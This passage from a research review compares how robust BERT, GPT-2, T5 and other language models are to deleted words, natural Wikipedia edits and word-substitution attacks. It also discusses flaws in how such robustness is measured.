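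The effect also appears in summarisation. When nouns were removed from news articles, GPT-2 kept 97% of its score on ROUGE-1, which measures word overlap with a reference summary, and T5 kept 62%. But T5 had scored much higher on the intact articles, and without nouns both models scored about 0.21.

### Edits that change the right answer

A robustness test assumes that the correct answer stays the same after an edit. This is often false on CoLA. Dropping the verb turns "The soup was good", which is grammatical, into "The soup good", which is not. A classifier that answers "ungrammatical" after the edit is right, but the test still uses the old label and counts an error. If dropping verbs made every sentence ungrammatical, a perfect classifier would give them all the same answer, and its correlation with the old labels would be zero.

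BERT's score of 0.05 for dropped verbs on CoLA may therefore reflect good grammatical judgement more than fragility. GPT-2 scored 0.24, possibly because it failed to detect some of the missing verbs. CoLA contributes more to GPT-2's overall lead than any other task, so this possibility matters a great deal for the study's conclusion.

Edits can change the correct answer in other tasks too. "A man plays a guitar" and "A man plays a flute" become identical when their nouns are removed, so a higher similarity rating would be correct. In QNLI, the removed noun may be the answer to the question. Some of the errors are genuine, though. In one example from Neerudu and colleagues, changing "him" to "her" throughout an MNLI pair changed BERT's answer from "neutral" to "contradiction", although the relation between the sentences had not changed.

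### Other differences between the three models

Even with a better score, this comparison could not isolate the training objective:

| | BERT-base | GPT-2 | T5-base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining objective | masked | causal | writing out hidden stretches of text |
| Attention | bidirectional | causal | bidirectional in the encoder, causal in the decoder |
| Parameters | 110 million | about 120 million | about 220 million |
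| Pretraining text | books and Wikipedia | web pages linked from Reddit | filtered web pages |
| Tokenizer vocabulary | about 30,000 | about 50,000 | about 32,000 |
| Readout in the layer tests | classification token | last token | decoder vectors |
| Source of the fine-tuned version | downloaded | the researchers | the researchers |

The tokenizers matter most for changed characters, because each one splits a misspelt word differently. Fine-tuning may matter too, since GPT-2's low clean scores could come partly from how the group fine-tuned it. Editing single positions showed no clear sign of causal attention's bias towards the start of a text. Dropping the first word hurt GPT-2 more than BERT on STS-B (0.93 against 0.98) but less on CoLA (0.75 against 0.48). Comparing models matched on data, such as the Ettin pairs, would remove several of these differences.

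### Natural edits in reading comprehension

Dropping every verb is unrealistic. In *Pay Attention to Real World Perturbations!*, Wu, Schlegel and Batista-Navarro (2025) instead used edits that people had made to Wikipedia articles. They replaced each Wikipedia passage in SQuAD with another version from the article's edit history, keeping only passages that still contained the annotated answers to at least one question.

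They tested 16 fine-tuned encoders, four sizes of Flan-T5 (a version of T5 trained to follow instructions) and several decoders with up to 40 billion parameters. SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. These are the relative changes in score, from best to worst:

| Models | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Encoders | −0.2% to −1.0% | −0.4% to −1.5% |
| Flan-T5 | −0.7% to −1.0% | −0.6% to −1.4% |
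| Decoders | +0.4% to −1.0% | +0.4% to −5.4% |

Apart from Falcon 7B, which lost 5.4%, the three types of model were about equally robust. The scores are not strictly comparable, because a decoder's answer counted as correct if it contained the right words. The overall relative change can also understate the effect of the edits. DistilBERT lost 2.8% on answerable questions but gained 1.7% on unanswerable ones, so its overall loss was only 0.7%. It may have answered "unanswerable" more often after the edits.

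The models also tended to fail on the same passages, scoring at least 0.86 on the researchers' measure of how far errors transfer from one model to another. Errors depended mainly on where the edit fell. The sentence with the answer was unchanged in 71.5% of the cases where every encoder stayed correct, but in only 34.5% of those where at least one encoder went wrong. The kind of edit made little difference, and even improvements to the writing caused errors.

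Wu and colleagues then built two harder test sets from questions that at least one encoder answered correctly with one version of the passage and incorrectly with the other. On these, Flan-T5 lost 6% to 14% and the decoders lost 4% to 28%. GPT-4o lost 8% on one set and 6% on the other. In one case, an editor had added people to a list of a university's alumni, including a former chief operating officer of Goldman Sachs. When asked which Goldman Sachs CEO had studied there, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3 switched from the right person to the former chief operating officer.

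The harder sets show that errors carry over to newer models, but we can't use them to rank encoders against decoders, because encoder errors determined which questions were included. Some of the questions may also be faulty. When people checked 210 edited passages that had misled encoders, they could not find the correct answer in 14%. If a similar share of the harder questions is faulty, this alone could explain GPT-4o's losses.

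Thirteen decoders also lost an average of 22% on DROP, a dataset that often requires counting or arithmetic, compared with 4% on yes-or-no questions. An edit that updates a number can change the correct total, so some answers counted as errors on DROP may be right, and the human check covered only SQuAD.

Training encoders on naturally edited passages helped the weakest model most. DistilBERT's loss on one of the harder sets shrank from 32% to 18%, but its score on the original passages fell from 70.5 to 63.4. The same training did not help RoBERTa-large on that set.

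### Extra training and model size under attack

The route by which a model reaches its final task can also affect its robustness. Turbal, Mazur and colleagues (2025), in *On Adversarial Robustness of Language Models in Transfer Learning*, fine-tuned models to detect hate speech, political bias or gender bias. They either trained a model directly on 600 texts for the target task, or first trained it on 12,000 texts from one of the other two tasks. Then they attacked it by substituting words. These are the average attack success rates over the three tasks:

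| Model | Parameters | Direct fine-tuning | With related training first |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 110 million | 46.5% | 53.0% |
| BERT-large | 340 million | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| RoBERTa | 125 million | 41.5% | 49.0% |
| RoBERTa-large | 355 million | 40.6% | 44.7% |
| GPT-2 | 117 million | 43.9% | 48.8% |
| GPT-2 Medium | 345 million | 40.5% | 45.3% |
| GPT-2 Large | 762 million | 44.2% | 44.8% |

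The additional training made every model in the table easier to attack on average, and often raised its clean accuracy. On gender bias, GPT-2's accuracy rose from 76.3% to 79.1%, but the attack success rate rose from 39.7% to 47.8%. The attack success rate rose least in the largest model of each family. With direct fine-tuning, GPT-2 and the two encoder families had similar attack success rates, so there is little reason here to consider the causal objective more robust than the masked one.

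Size alone doesn't reliably make a classifier robust. In *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, Howe, McKenzie and colleagues (2024) added a classifier layer to causal models and fine-tuned them on 20,000 examples per task. Their Pythia models ranged from 7.6 million to about 12 billion parameters. On film reviews, attacks succeeded almost every time against the smallest model but less than 20% of the time against the largest. On spam detection, however, a model with 6.7 billion parameters was easier to attack than one with 124 million, and when the task was to compare word lengths, size made no difference. Larger Qwen2.5 models were somewhat more robust on two of four tasks.

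The film-review result is also a reason for caution in comparing one BERT with one GPT-2, since robustness varied greatly among models with the same objective and pretraining data. Wu and colleagues found no steady effect of model size on robustness to natural edits either. On one of their harder sets, the Qwen2.5 models with 3, 7 and 14 billion parameters lost 13%, 8% and 12%, respectively.

Like the ratio score, the attack success rate favours a classifier that always gives the same answer, because no attack can change that answer. It therefore has to be reported alongside accuracy on clean text.

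Size had a clearer effect when Howe and colleagues trained models on attacked examples. Larger models needed fewer of these examples but more computing power to become robust. When attacker and defender both doubled their computing power, attacks succeeded more often at every size tested, but the attacker's advantage was smaller against larger models.
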